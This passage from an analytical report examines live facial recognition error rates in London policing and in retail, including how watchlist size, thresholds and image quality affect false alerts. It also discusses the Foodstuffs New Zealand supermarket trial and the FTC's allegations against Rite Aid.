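Mansfield's test allows a rough estimate of how many listed people the software missed in London. If the software finds 79 per cent of those who pass the cameras, the 2,067 or so correct alerts in 2024–25 imply about 550 misses. The true number could be much higher, because real enrolment images are often older and worse than the volunteers' photographs, and some people hide their faces. People who avoid the cameras altogether don't count as misses.

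### Arrests and crime in Croydon

The police's main evidence that live facial recognition reduces crime comes from fixed cameras in Croydon. The Metropolitan Police used the cameras in 24 operations, which led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 470,000 people walked past, and the cameras produced one false alert, after which officers briefly stopped the person. The force reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same period a year earlier, and that offences against women and girls fell by 21 per cent.

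Arresting that many wanted people could plausibly reduce local crime, especially as 61 per cent of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon. But the force compared crime in the area only with crime there a year earlier, and published no comparison with similar town centres, where crime may also have fallen. As Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) points out, the force also gave no evidence directly linking the fall in offences against women and girls to the technology.

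The fall in crime has other possible explanations. Specialist officers and neighbourhood teams were on the street during every operation, and their presence might have deterred crime without the cameras. The force chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and crime often falls anyway in places chosen when it is unusually high. The force had also used live facial recognition in Croydon before the pilot, so the comparison period may have included the technology too.

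I think the arrests are much better evidence than the fall in crime. They show that the system can find wanted people on a busy street, but not how many of them officers would have found without it. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* nevertheless presents the planned cameras in the West End and Soho as building on Croydon's success.

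### The figures of 0.04, 4 and 5.5 per cent

Some press reports about shops quote error rates far higher than any of these. *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026) describes customers whom staff wrongly accused in shops that use Facewatch. It cites the National Physical Laboratory for false positive rates "for facial recognition technology" of 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people.

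The figures are genuine. They come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec software that police use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. The test did not cover live cameras or Facewatch. The laboratory took still photographs of the volunteers and ran 3,914 searches against a database of about 180,000 images that did not include the person in the photograph. It counted a false positive whenever the software returned at least one candidate with a similarity score above 0.8.

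In police use, a trained operator and then an investigator would review such a candidate, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A false alert in a live system affects the passer-by, whereas a false match in a retrospective search affects someone in the database, who could become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with.

The rates also depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.9, the laboratory found no false positives for any group, but the share of searches that found the right person fell from 99 to 92 per cent. The 5.5 per cent figure is therefore not a Black customer's chance of a false match on entering a shop.

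Shops still have some reason to worry, though. The table shows false positive rates from the Cognitec test and from the live Corsight test at a low threshold. Both tests used about 180,000 images. The two products score similarity differently, so readers can compare groups within a column but not one column with the other.

| Group | Corsight, live, threshold 45 | Cognitec, retrospective, threshold 0.8 |
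|---|---|---|
| Black women | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Asian women | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| White men | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Black women had the most false positives with both products, and white people had almost none. NeoFace also produced more false alerts for Black volunteers at low thresholds. These results are weaker evidence than three independent tests would be, because the laboratory used nearly the same 400 people each time, and a few people with easily confused faces could affect all three. They are still a good reason to ask for any shop system's results by ethnicity and sex, at the threshold the shop uses.

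Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a retrospective facial recognition system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

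## Why an error rate changes with the list, the threshold and the crowd

The National Physical Laboratory used a simple rule to scale its Corsight result for about 180,000 images down to shorter lists. The same rule can turn a police force's false alert rate into an estimate for a shop with a different list, but only under certain conditions.

### How false alerts grow with the list

Suppose that each comparison between a passing face and a listed image of somebody else has a small chance *e* of scoring above the threshold. The chance that it stays below is 1 − *e*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all *N* of them stay below is (1 − *e*)ᴺ. Someone who isn't on the list therefore has this chance of causing a false alert:

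false alert rate = 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ

When the result is small, it is almost *N* × *e*, because two comparisons hardly ever go wrong in the same pass. A list *c* times as long therefore gives about *c* times as many false alerts from the same crowd.

Corsight's seven false alerts in 3,988 walks at threshold 55 imply an *e* of about 1 in 100 million. With a list of 18,000 images, the software can make this error 18,000 times each time someone walks past, which gives the laboratory's figure of 1 in 5,700. With 100,000 images, the rate would be about 1 in 1,030.

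There is some direct evidence that *e* stays the same as a list grows. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) reports error rates per comparison for simulated databases of 1,000 to 64,000 people and for real faces in databases of 1,000 and 10,000. The rates did not change with size, apart from some instability in the smallest simulated databases.

The share of listed people the system finds hardly depends on the list's length either, because a person's resemblance to their own photograph does not depend on who else is listed. The National Physical Laboratory therefore uses the same share, 89 per cent, for both of its shorter lists.

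The College of Policing tells forces that the size of the crowd greatly affects the number of false alerts and that the size of the watchlist does so "to a lesser extent". Under the rule, they matter equally, because the expected number of false alerts is the number of people passing × *N* × *e*. The College's advice fits police practice, where crowds vary much more than watchlists. In the Metropolitan Police log for 2026, one deployment scanned 1,699 faces and another scanned 59,184, while the longest watchlist was only about a quarter longer than the shortest. But the advice could mislead a retailer, because if ten stores merged their separate lists of equal length, each store would have about ten times as many false alerts from the same customers.

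### When the rule fails

Some software doesn't follow the rule. NIST, the US standards institute, runs large tests of facial recognition algorithms. Its *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* derives the same formula but warns that a "significant minority" of search algorithms work differently. Some of them adjust their scores to keep the false alert rate constant as the list grows. The example NIST links to is from NEC, which also makes London's software. London may use a different version, but it isn't safe to assume that its false alert rate would rise or fall in proportion to the size of its list.

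Multiplying also stops working when the rate is large. At threshold 40, the Corsight software raised a false alert on 10.24 per cent of walks by Black women. For a list of 1.8 million images, multiplying that rate by ten would give 102 per cent, which is impossible, while the full formula gives 66 per cent.

A harder problem is that *e* is an average, and some pairs of people look far more alike than others. Adding a man's brother to a watchlist could raise the man's own chance of a false alert more than adding thousands of strangers. In the Corsight test, one woman had five of the seven false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory doesn't say whether all five matched her to the same custody photograph, but suppose they did. A watchlist made from a random tenth of the original would probably leave that photograph out, and she would then have no false alerts. If it was included, the system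 would still wrongly flag her on about half her walks. The figure of 1 in 5,700 averages over both possibilities, so it may not describe any particular list well.

The length of a list can also be ambiguous. The 180,000 images in the test showed only about 116,000 people, because some had been in custody more than once. A second photograph of the same person probably adds less risk than a photograph of someone new. If it added none, the rate for a list of 18,000 different people would be about 1 in 3,700 instead of 1 in 5,700.

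The mix of people on the list also matters, because software confuses people of the same sex, age and ethnicity more often than people who differ. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, call this the "watchlist imbalance effect". They tested open-source software on photographs of about 13,000 people. In single comparisons, the software was almost four times as likely to confuse two women as two men, and it confused a woman with a man far less often. But when 90 per cent of the people on a long list were men, men had more false matches than women.

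A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the chance of confusing two men is *e*, two women 4*e*, and a man with a woman *e*/10. Against a list of 9,000 men and 1,000 women, a man's risk of a false match is 9,000*e* + 100*e*, or 9,100*e*, and a woman's is 4,000*e* + 900*e*, or 4,900*e*. Drozdowski and colleagues found that this kind of formula somewhat overestimated the number of false matches but predicted the differences between men and women very accurately.

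The list in the Corsight test was balanced, with about 30,000 images for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. A real list of wanted people or suspected shoplifters will have a different mix. If a shop's list contains an unusually large number of young Black women, young Black women who shop there will probably trigger more false alerts than the test suggests, even if the two lists are the same length.

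Finally, *e* depends on the pictures as well as the software. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) shows that false matches can increase greatly when a face is blurred or small enough.

### From a false alert rate to alert precision

To calculate alert precision, let *p* be the prevalence, *T* the true positive identification rate and *F* the false positive identification rate. Among everyone who passes, a share *pT* are listed people who cause a correct alert, and a share (1 − *p*)*F* are unlisted people who cause a false one. So:

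alert precision = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The table applies this formula to the Corsight results at threshold 55, where *T* is 0.893.

| Images on the list | False alert rate | Precision if 1 passer-by in 1,500 is listed | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 1 in 57,000 | 97% | 84% |
| 18,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 77% | 34% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,030 | 38% | 8% |

A prevalence of 1 in 1,500 is realistic for some police deployments. In Ilford on 6 January 2026, the Metropolitan Police recorded 12 correct alerts among an estimated 18,285 faces. The shop figures, a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and a list of 100,000, are illustrative and don't come from any retailer's records.

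With the same software and threshold, precision, the share of alerts that are correct, still ranges from 8 to 97 per cent. With a watchlist of 18,000 images, most alerts are false when fewer than about 1 in 5,100 passers-by are on the list.

The proportion of listed people in a crowd can vary greatly between places that use almost the same list. The Metropolitan Police log shows seven correct alerts among 2,871 faces in Deptford on 27 July, or about 1 in 410, and one among 28,189 in Leicester Square on 6 August. Both lists had about 18,000 entries. The face counts are estimates and the system probably missed some listed people, but these errors are unlikely to explain a nearly seventyfold difference.

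Each column of the table holds prevalence fixed, but in practice more of the people passing will be on a longer list. If the added people were as likely to come past as those already listed, prevalence and the false alert rate would rise together and precision would hardly change. For example, a list of 1,800 with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and a list of 18,000 with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 both give a precision of 84 per cent. Precision falls when a shop adds people who are unlikely to visit it, such as people from other towns, because they mostly add chances of a mistake. Limiting the list to local offenders therefore improves precision.

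The percentages in the table are not forecasts for London. London's confirmed false alert rate in 2026 was about 1 in 270,000, using different software, a strict threshold and a list of around 18,000. If that software finds 79 per cent of listed people, as it did in the laboratory, about 99 per cent of its alerts would be correct when 1 in 1,500 people scanned is on the list, and 96 per cent when 1 in 10,000 is. A shop that matched London's false alert rate could therefore get mostly correct alerts even if few of its visitors were listed.

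A system can have a low false alert rate and still produce no correct alerts. The railway trial that Big Brother Watch criticised had a false alert rate as low as London's, but all of its alerts were false.

The Corsight percentages also depend heavily on one volunteer, a woman who had most of the false alerts. Without her, the 77 per cent in the table would become 92 per cent.

### What a lower threshold costs

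The next table shows the likely results at four thresholds for 150,000 passers-by, of whom 100 are on a list of 18,000 images. It uses the Corsight test results and the scaling rule.

| Threshold | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94 | 180 | 34% |
| 50 | 92 | 79 | 54% |
| 55 | 89 | 26 | 77% |
| 60 | 87 | 8 | 92% |

Lowering the threshold from 55 to 50 triples the false alerts but finds only two or three more of the 100 listed people. Someone who knows only that a shop uses "the software the police tested" cannot tell which of these rows applies to the shop.

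A stricter threshold can compensate for a longer list. The National Physical Laboratory found that raising the Corsight threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false alert rate. A list ten times as long would therefore need a threshold 11 or 12 points higher to keep the rate the same. Raising the threshold that far from 45 would reduce the share of listed people found from 94 to about 88 per cent. If a retailer lengthens its list without changing the threshold, its customers will trigger more false alerts.

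Staff who check each alert can catch some mistakes, but a longer list may make their job harder because it is more likely to contain a very close lookalike. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. They showed people photographs of a "culprit" and later asked them to pick that person out of six pictures. In some lineups, the researchers replaced the culprit with the closest lookalike that software could find among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. The larger the collection, the more often people picked the innocent lookalike, and the more confident they were.

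The experiment tested memory and used only photographs of Black men. A guard who can compare two pictures side by side has an easier task, so the effect may be smaller in a shop. Even so, the share of false alerts that staff dismiss may depend on the length of the list.

### Customers who keep coming back

Many people visit the same supermarket far more often than they walk past a police van. If each visit has an independent chance *F* of a false alert, the chance of at least one in *n* visits is 1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ. With the illustrative list of 100,000 images, *F* is 1 in 1,030, so a customer who visits twice a week for a year, or about 100 times, has about a 9 per cent chance of at least one false alert. With 18,000 images the chance is 1.7 per cent, and with 1,800 it is about 0.2 per cent.

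Visits are probably not independent, though. If a customer looks like someone who stays on the list, the system may mistake her for that person again on later visits.

In the Corsight test, some volunteers set off false alerts repeatedly. At threshold 45, the software raised 48 false alerts. If these had fallen at random among the 401 volunteers, about 45 people would have had at least one, but only 27 did. At threshold 50, 21 false alerts involved ten people, when about 20 would be expected by chance. But each volunteer made all their walks on one day, in the same weather and probably the same clothes, so the test can't show whether the same people would still have false alerts months later, with different hair or in different light.

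The same average error rate can affect customers very differently, depending on whether the errors fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose 1,000 regular customers each make 100 visits a year to the shop with 100,000 images on its list. The system would raise about 97 false alerts. If the errors were independent, about 93 customers would have at least one, and hardly anyone would have more than two. If the system instead mistook a few customers for somebody else on half their visits, two people would account for nearly all the alerts. The shop's published error rate would be the same in both cases, but in the second, those two people could hardly shop there, and they might have the same trouble at other stores that used the same list.

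People can also pass police cameras repeatedly, especially fixed ones on a local high street. But the Croydon pilot ran only 24 operations in six months, so even someone who walked past once during every operation would have passed the cameras 24 times. Regular customers of a shop that scans everyone during opening hours pass its cameras many more times.

### When a shop can have the lower rate

The same arithmetic can give a shop a lower false alert rate than the police. Suppose a small retailer lists only 200 people, with one photograph each, and uses the Corsight software at threshold 55. If its cameras and photographs are as good as those in the test, the rule predicts a false alert rate of about 1 in 510,000. That is about one-ninetieth of the rate for a police deployment with 18,000 images and the same settings, and it is also lower than London's confirmed rate of 1 in 270,000. Even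 if only 1 visitor in 10,000 was on the list, about 98 per cent of the alerts would be correct. A customer who made 100 visits would have about a 1 in 5,100 chance of a false alert. A higher threshold would reduce that risk further.

These inputs are illustrative too, and shops often take their enrolment images from their own cameras, whose pictures may be less clear than custody photographs. But the example shows that a shop's false alert rate need not be high. It also shows how much the rate depends on keeping the list short. If the retailer joined a scheme that expanded its list to 20,000 names, the predicted rate would rise to about 1 in 5,100, even with the same software, camera and customers.

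### What to know before using another site's figure

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* that standard test results often fail to carry over to real use because the images, database size and people differ. They note that the National Physical Laboratory's study of London's software included few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12. This matters for supermarkets, where children come in with their parents every day.

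The worry about size applies mainly to databases of hundreds of millions of faces. Most watchlists are much shorter, so for a shop the people and the pictures are probably the bigger concern. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) proposes a way to predict failures in large databases.

Before applying a police figure to a shop, or one shop's figure to another, a reader needs to know:

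- which software and version each site uses, and whether its false alert rate rises with the length of the list
- the threshold at each site, and the share of listed people that the system finds at that threshold
- how many images and how many different people are on each list, and how similar they are to the people who pass in age, sex and ethnicity
- whether the cameras, lighting and enrolment images are of similar quality
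- whether the published rate is a share of all faces or of all alerts, and how the operator decided which alerts were false
- how many false alerts the rate is based on, and how many different people had them
- roughly what share of the people passing are on the list
- how often the same person passes the camera.

If some of these facts are missing, measuring the rate at the new site is safer. OSAC says this takes thousands or tens of thousands of passes, which a busy supermarket can record in a few weeks. But to be reasonably sure that its rate was no higher than London's 1 in 270,000, a shop would need about 810,000 passes with no false alerts, by the 3/*n* rule. With 2,000 visits a day, that would take more than a year, and staff would have to find out whether each alert was correct.

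## How the technology has performed in shops

Few retailers have published enough about their systems for outsiders to work out an error rate. The fullest figures come from Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket co-operative that tested live facial recognition in 25 stores in 2024 while the country's privacy regulator monitored it. The best-documented failure was at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used the technology until 2020 without telling its customers.

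### A trial in 25 supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island has used facial recognition in some of its more than 300 stores since at least 2018. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* reports that a consumer organisation found it in 29 stores in 2022, and that the deputy privacy commissioner said the company did not seem to have recorded whether the technology kept people safe. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended a trial to find out, and it ran from 8 February to 7 September 2024.

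The watchlists in the trial were much more targeted than Facewatch's. Each store kept its own list and did not share it, and staff were supposed to add only people who had behaved in a seriously harmful way, particularly violent offenders. They could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable. Two trained employees had to verify each alert before anyone acted on it. But the cameras still scanned everyone who came in. The system deleted almost all the images within a minute, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*.

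The stores started with a threshold of 90 per cent and raised it to 92.5 per cent during the trial. These percentages are similarity scores, not the chance that a match is correct. The stores raised the threshold after false matches had harmed two people, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025), a law firm's summary. The published totals therefore combine alerts from both thresholds.

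### How many of the alerts were right

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner counts 225,972,004 face scans and 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches. That leaves 534 unconfirmed.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per scan | 1,742 ÷ 225,972,004 | about 1 in 130,000 |
| Unconfirmed alerts per scan | 534 ÷ 225,972,004 | about 1 in 423,000 |
| Unconfirmed share of alerts | 534 ÷ 1,742 | 31% |

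These figures can't be compared directly with London's, because the New Zealand total includes many scans of the same person. It works out at about 42,000 scans per store per day, far more than the number of people who shop in a supermarket. New Zealand's rate of false alerts seems lower, at one for every 423,000 scans even if every unconfirmed alert was false. The Metropolitan Police have one confirmed false alert for about every 270,000 faces.

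If each store had 2,000 visits a day, for example, the cameras scanned each visitor about 21 times, and there was one unconfirmed alert for roughly every 20,000 visits. The rate of false alerts per visit could then be more than ten times London's rate per face. Checking this would require the trial's actual visitor numbers, but the published totals cover only scans.

Some of the 534 unconfirmed alerts were probably false alerts that staff recognised as such, but others may have been correct. The customer may have left before two employees could compare the pictures, or staff may not have recorded their decision. Confirmed alerts could also be wrong, since confirmation means only that employees thought two faces matched.

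Alert precision was 69 per cent if staff confirmed every correct alert and no false ones. It was higher if some unconfirmed alerts were correct, and lower if some confirmed alerts were false. The totals don't show how many listed people walked in without triggering an alert.

The company, Foodstuffs North Island, describes its results much more favourably. In *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*, its general counsel, Julian Benefield, says of the 1,742 alerts that "we've gotten it right over 98% of the time". He seems to count an alert as right unless someone found out that staff had approached the wrong person. The figure can't be the share of alerts that staff confirmed.

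### Customers approached by mistake

Scarlatti, the analytics firm that evaluated the trial, found that staff approached the wrong person nine times and told two of those people to leave. The nine mistakes were about 0.5 per cent of alerts, but staff approached people after only about half of the alerts, so roughly 1 approach in 97 was a mistake. Consumer NZ had made the same point about the preliminary results, when the company knew of five mistakes. The share of approaches is the more useful figure for a customer whom staff have just stopped.

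The true number may be higher because the stores kept poor records. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post on a civil liberties website, Sagen went through the Commissioner's full report and found up to 13 cases in which the checks had failed. In another 104 cases, the notes were too unclear to tell whether the checks had failed. In 31 of these, staff had definitely approached someone but had not recorded whether the person was a match.

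Sagen adds the two groups together to get 117 "potential" failures. This is a fair upper limit but a poor estimate, because an incomplete note is not evidence that the person was innocent. If the nine known mistakes are the lower limit, between about 1 and 13 per cent of approaches went wrong. The range is wide because staff left notes incomplete, so better software would not narrow it.

Scarlatti attributed all nine mistakes to failures in the human process. Staff did fail as a safeguard in some cases. In Rotorua, employees banned a Māori woman from a store although she had shown them identification, according to Consumer NZ. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that she took a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. But human error is only part of the explanation in such cases, because when staff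 wrongly accept a match, the software has already picked out the wrong person.

Security guards also misidentify people without software, so the trial's mistakes need to be compared with those guards would have made anyway. The evaluator thought facial recognition most likely increased the chance of a wrongful approach, simply because staff approached more people, according to a passage of the Commissioner's report that Sagen quotes.

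After the two harmful cases, the stores raised the threshold, changed the rules for list images and for checking alerts, and retrained staff. The Commissioner reported that no more harmful incidents followed, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. This is encouraging, but there had been only two incidents beforehand, so a few months without another could be luck, and nobody can tell which changes helped.

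The stores did not record the ethnicity of the people they misidentified, so it is also impossible to tell whether the mistakes fell disproportionately on Māori and Pacific customers. Foodstuffs has said that the software's developer used data from Polynesian and Indigenous Australian people, among others. But Webster said that the software had not been trained on New Zealand's population and that he could not be completely confident about bias.

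### Rite Aid's watchlist

Foodstuffs limited its lists to one store and to serious behaviour, while Rite Aid did almost the opposite. In a federal court complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Rite Aid of using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The details below are the FTC's allegations, which no court has tested because Rite Aid settled.

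Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid put facial recognition into hundreds of stores, mostly in and around large cities. It told employees not to reveal this to customers or journalists. The company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". It built a list of at least tens of thousands of people and generally kept their entries indefinitely. The system compared customers with people enrolled at stores on the other side of the country. Most entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

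Many of the pictures were bad. Staff took them from security footage, photographed people with mobile phones, and sometimes photographed a driving licence or a video monitor. Rite Aid's written standards required even lighting, a face turned towards the camera and no glasses, but the company often ignored them. One employee told the supplier that most of the images from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate. The cameras did not adjust to changing daylight, and many of the incidents that led staff to enrol someone happened at night, when the pictures were worst.

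The system produced thousands of false alerts, some of them clearly implausible. Over five days, a single enrolment image generated more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx added a picture that had produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5 per cent of all alerts in the system during that time. Over 99 per cent of the alerts for this picture came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of them, and it was always "Bad Match".

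In the Corsight test of police software, a few volunteers accounted for most of the false alerts. At Rite Aid, the problem also came from the list, where one poor picture could resemble many customers. Using the same list nationwide made this much worse. Between December 2019 and July 2020, stores received over 5,000 alerts for people enrolled more than 100 miles away. A bad picture on a single store's list would affect only that store's customers.

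Rite Aid never found out how accurate its system was. It didn't ask its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software, and the contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. It didn't measure false alerts during its pilot, and it switched to a second supplier without seeking test results from them. Company policy required employees to record in the new system whether each alert was correct, but they left about two-thirds of alerts without an outcome, so nobody can calculate what share were correct, even with the company's own data.

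Rite Aid employees had to catch the system's errors but were poorly equipped to do so. They usually couldn't see the similarity score, and the company never taught them how to compare faces. They were supposed to call out the person's name before asking them to leave, but most database entries had no name. When told only to observe a customer or offer help, employees recorded telling the person to leave more often than watching them.

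In one case, the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before noticing the mistake. In another, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

The FTC did not publish false alert rates by race or sex, which would have been hard to calculate without good records, but it had indirect evidence. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false, and alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in mainly Black or Asian areas, or when the person on the list had a typically female name. Rite Aid had also installed the system where more ethnic minority customers would encounter it. About 60 per cent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with about 20 per cent of all its stores.

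Rite Aid said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition. It described the system as a pilot that ran in a limited number of stores and had ended more than three years earlier, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. The dispute about scale doesn't affect the strongest evidence, which is that the system matched the same person in more than 130 stores across the United States in five days, an impossible number of visits.

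The settlement, which needed court approval, banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC, the company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. If it later used another automated biometric security system, it would first need proof that the system was accurate, and it would have to notify people when it put them on a list or acted against them. It would also have to shut the system down if it had reason to believe that errors were contributing to a risk of harm.

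### Cameras, light and security footage

A poor picture can cause both missed matches and false ones. Blur, shadow or a tilted head hides some of the detail that distinguishes one face from another. The system may then miss a listed person because they score too low against their own picture. Two strangers can also look more alike without that detail, which is why Bhatta and colleagues found that blur could greatly increase false matches.

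Shop cameras often hang from the ceiling, so they film faces from a steep angle when customers are close. A camera 3 metres up points down at about 35 degrees to film a customer who is standing 2 metres away and whose eyes are 1.6 metres from the floor. At 6 metres, the angle is only about 13 degrees. A retailer can therefore get a better view by zooming in on people while they are still some way off, as long as nobody is walking in front of them.

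General security footage also has too few pixels for a good enrolment image. A two-megapixel camera covering 6 metres of shop floor captures about 20 pixels between a customer's eyes, while OSAC's usual minimum is 64. Staff may easily recognise a thief in such footage by their clothes and build, but the image of the face is a poor basis for a template.

Poor enrolment images do more lasting damage than poor live ones. Bad light when a customer walks past affects only that pass, but a bad picture on the list is compared with every face scanned at every store that shares the list until someone removes it. One Rite Aid picture caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day staff uploaded it, and it came with an instruction to contact the police.

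The Commissioner's report said that Foodstuffs should have checked for low-quality images before the trial began, and named this failure as one of four factors in a serious misidentification, according to Sagen. The company now reviews every list each quarter and can remove entries that have poor images or cause too many false alerts, whereas Rite Aid left such entries active even after hundreds of alerts.

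Police pictures can be poor too. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that low-quality images on Police Scotland's criminal history system made searches less effective. But the National Physical Laboratory tested live systems with near-ideal enrolment photographs, so its results can't show how well the software would work with pictures cut from shop footage. There is good reason to expect it to do worse with them.

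Suppliers' figures are a poor substitute for a test on site. IPVM, a trade publication about security cameras, tested commercial systems with different camera tilts, directions of approach and lighting, including low light and infrared. It found that the systems' performance differed significantly from suppliers' claims, according to Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real-world conditions*.

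### Facewatch's 99.98 per cent

Biometric Update reports a claim that Facewatch's system achieves 99.98 per cent accuracy by using two algorithms and human review. The meaning of that figure depends heavily on what it is a percentage of, which the claim does not specify.

An error rate of 0.02 per cent could mean that 0.02 per cent of alerts are wrong, so 50,000 alerts a month would include about ten errors. It could also mean that 0.02 per cent of the faces scanned cause a false alert, or 200 in every million. Under this second reading, if 1 visitor in 10,000 was on the watchlist and the system found 90 per cent of them, only about 31 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

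A third possibility is that the system correctly classifies 99.98 per cent of all the faces it scans, whether or not they are on the list. This would be a very weak claim. If 1 visitor in 10,000 is on the list, a system that never flagged anyone would be right for the other 9,999, or 99.99 per cent of visitors.

The first meaning seems the most likely, since Facewatch's figure includes human review and people review alerts, not every passing face. Only 1 alert in 5,000 would then be wrong, which would be remarkable. In London's police log for 2026, about 1 alert in 170 was wrong, although that figure counts alerts before an officer has checked them. At Foodstuffs, where two employees were supposed to check every match, about 1 approach in 97 was a known mistake, which is some fifty times the error rate Facewatch would have.

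Facewatch would also need a way of finding its errors. The police often establish who somebody is after an alert, but a shop may never learn the name of a customer it has turned away. If an innocent person leaves without complaining, Facewatch probably never records the mistake. A count of ten errors in 50,000 alerts could therefore be just the number of complaints that Facewatch accepted.

The claim was reported without the name of an independent tester, so it is best treated as the company's own. The same applies to Facewatch's earlier figure of 99.87 per cent "in live conditions". If both figures measure the same thing, errors have fallen by about 85 per cent, but neither figure is defined well enough to check this.

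Laboratory scores don't help to interpret Facewatch's claim. The best algorithms score up to 99.95 per cent in standard evaluations, according to Canmetin and colleagues, but not under shop conditions. To support its figure, Facewatch would need to publish the number of faces, alerts and confirmed errors over a fixed period, and explain how it checked the alerts that nobody complained about.

### Whether the systems reduce crime

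Retailers justify the technology's mistakes by pointing to the crime it prevents. The best evidence that it prevents crime again comes from Foodstuffs. Scarlatti estimated that facial recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour in the trial stores by 16 per cent, or around 100 events, including assaults, abuse and disorderly conduct. It attributed about half of the reduction to staff who approached repeat offenders, and the rest to people staying away.

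The estimate is less reliable than the trial's original design would have made it. The plan was to compare stores that had facial recognition with similar stores that did not. But the comparison stores lost enthusiasm and stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluators had to rely more on how outcomes changed over time, according to Sagen. The stores were also not randomly assigned. Changes in staffing, policing or how employees recorded incidents could therefore account for some of the apparent effect.

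At least one of these problems could understate the benefit rather than exaggerate it. Recorded retail crime across the company's stores was 41 per cent higher in July to September 2024 than a year earlier, so a simple comparison with the previous year could have hidden a real improvement in the trial stores.

Consumer NZ also doubted the numbers because they didn't fit Foodstuffs' earlier reports. The company's preliminary estimate was that the technology had prevented 130 incidents of assault and abuse in 25 stores, but in an earlier six-month period it had reported only 130 such incidents in all 320 of its stores. The final estimate is similarly hard to explain. If about 115 events, the company's latest figure for the trial, are 16 per cent of the expected total, then the 25 stores should have expected about 720. Either the evaluators counted a much wider range of behaviour, or the trial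 stores were unusually dangerous or recorded incidents far more thoroughly. Foodstuffs refused to give Consumer NZ data that would have helped explain the gap.

Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (August 2026) gives newer estimates. The evaluator now estimates the system prevented about 369 serious incidents between the start of the trial and the beginning of July 2026. Over that period, it reduced serious harmful behaviour by an estimated 13 per cent, shoplifting by 23 per cent and breaches of trespass notices by 31 per cent.

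On these figures, the effect on serious harm appears to have weakened. The 115 events during the seven-month trial average about 16 a month, and the remaining 254, over about 22 months, average between 11 and 12. If the number of stores stayed about the same, the benefit fell by almost 30 per cent. Offenders may have grown used to the cameras, or the system may have missed more of them at the higher threshold. The difference could also be noise, since Foodstuffs gives no margin of error for either estimate.

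Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company, ran a three-month trial in three Christchurch stores from October 2025. It recorded 531 confirmed matches and no false positives, and staff reported that repeat offenders were less likely to return. The trial averaged about 59 confirmed matches per store per month, compared with about seven in the North Island trial. The southern stores may have had more offenders or longer watchlists, or they may have counted matches differently. Until the company explains the difference, its report of no false positives is hard to interpret.

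There is less evidence from Britain. Sainsbury's, which uses Facewatch, says that 90 per cent of the people the system identified did not return to its stores (SC Media, *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting*, 2026). It plans to expand the system from just over 55 stores to as many as 200 by the end of 2026.

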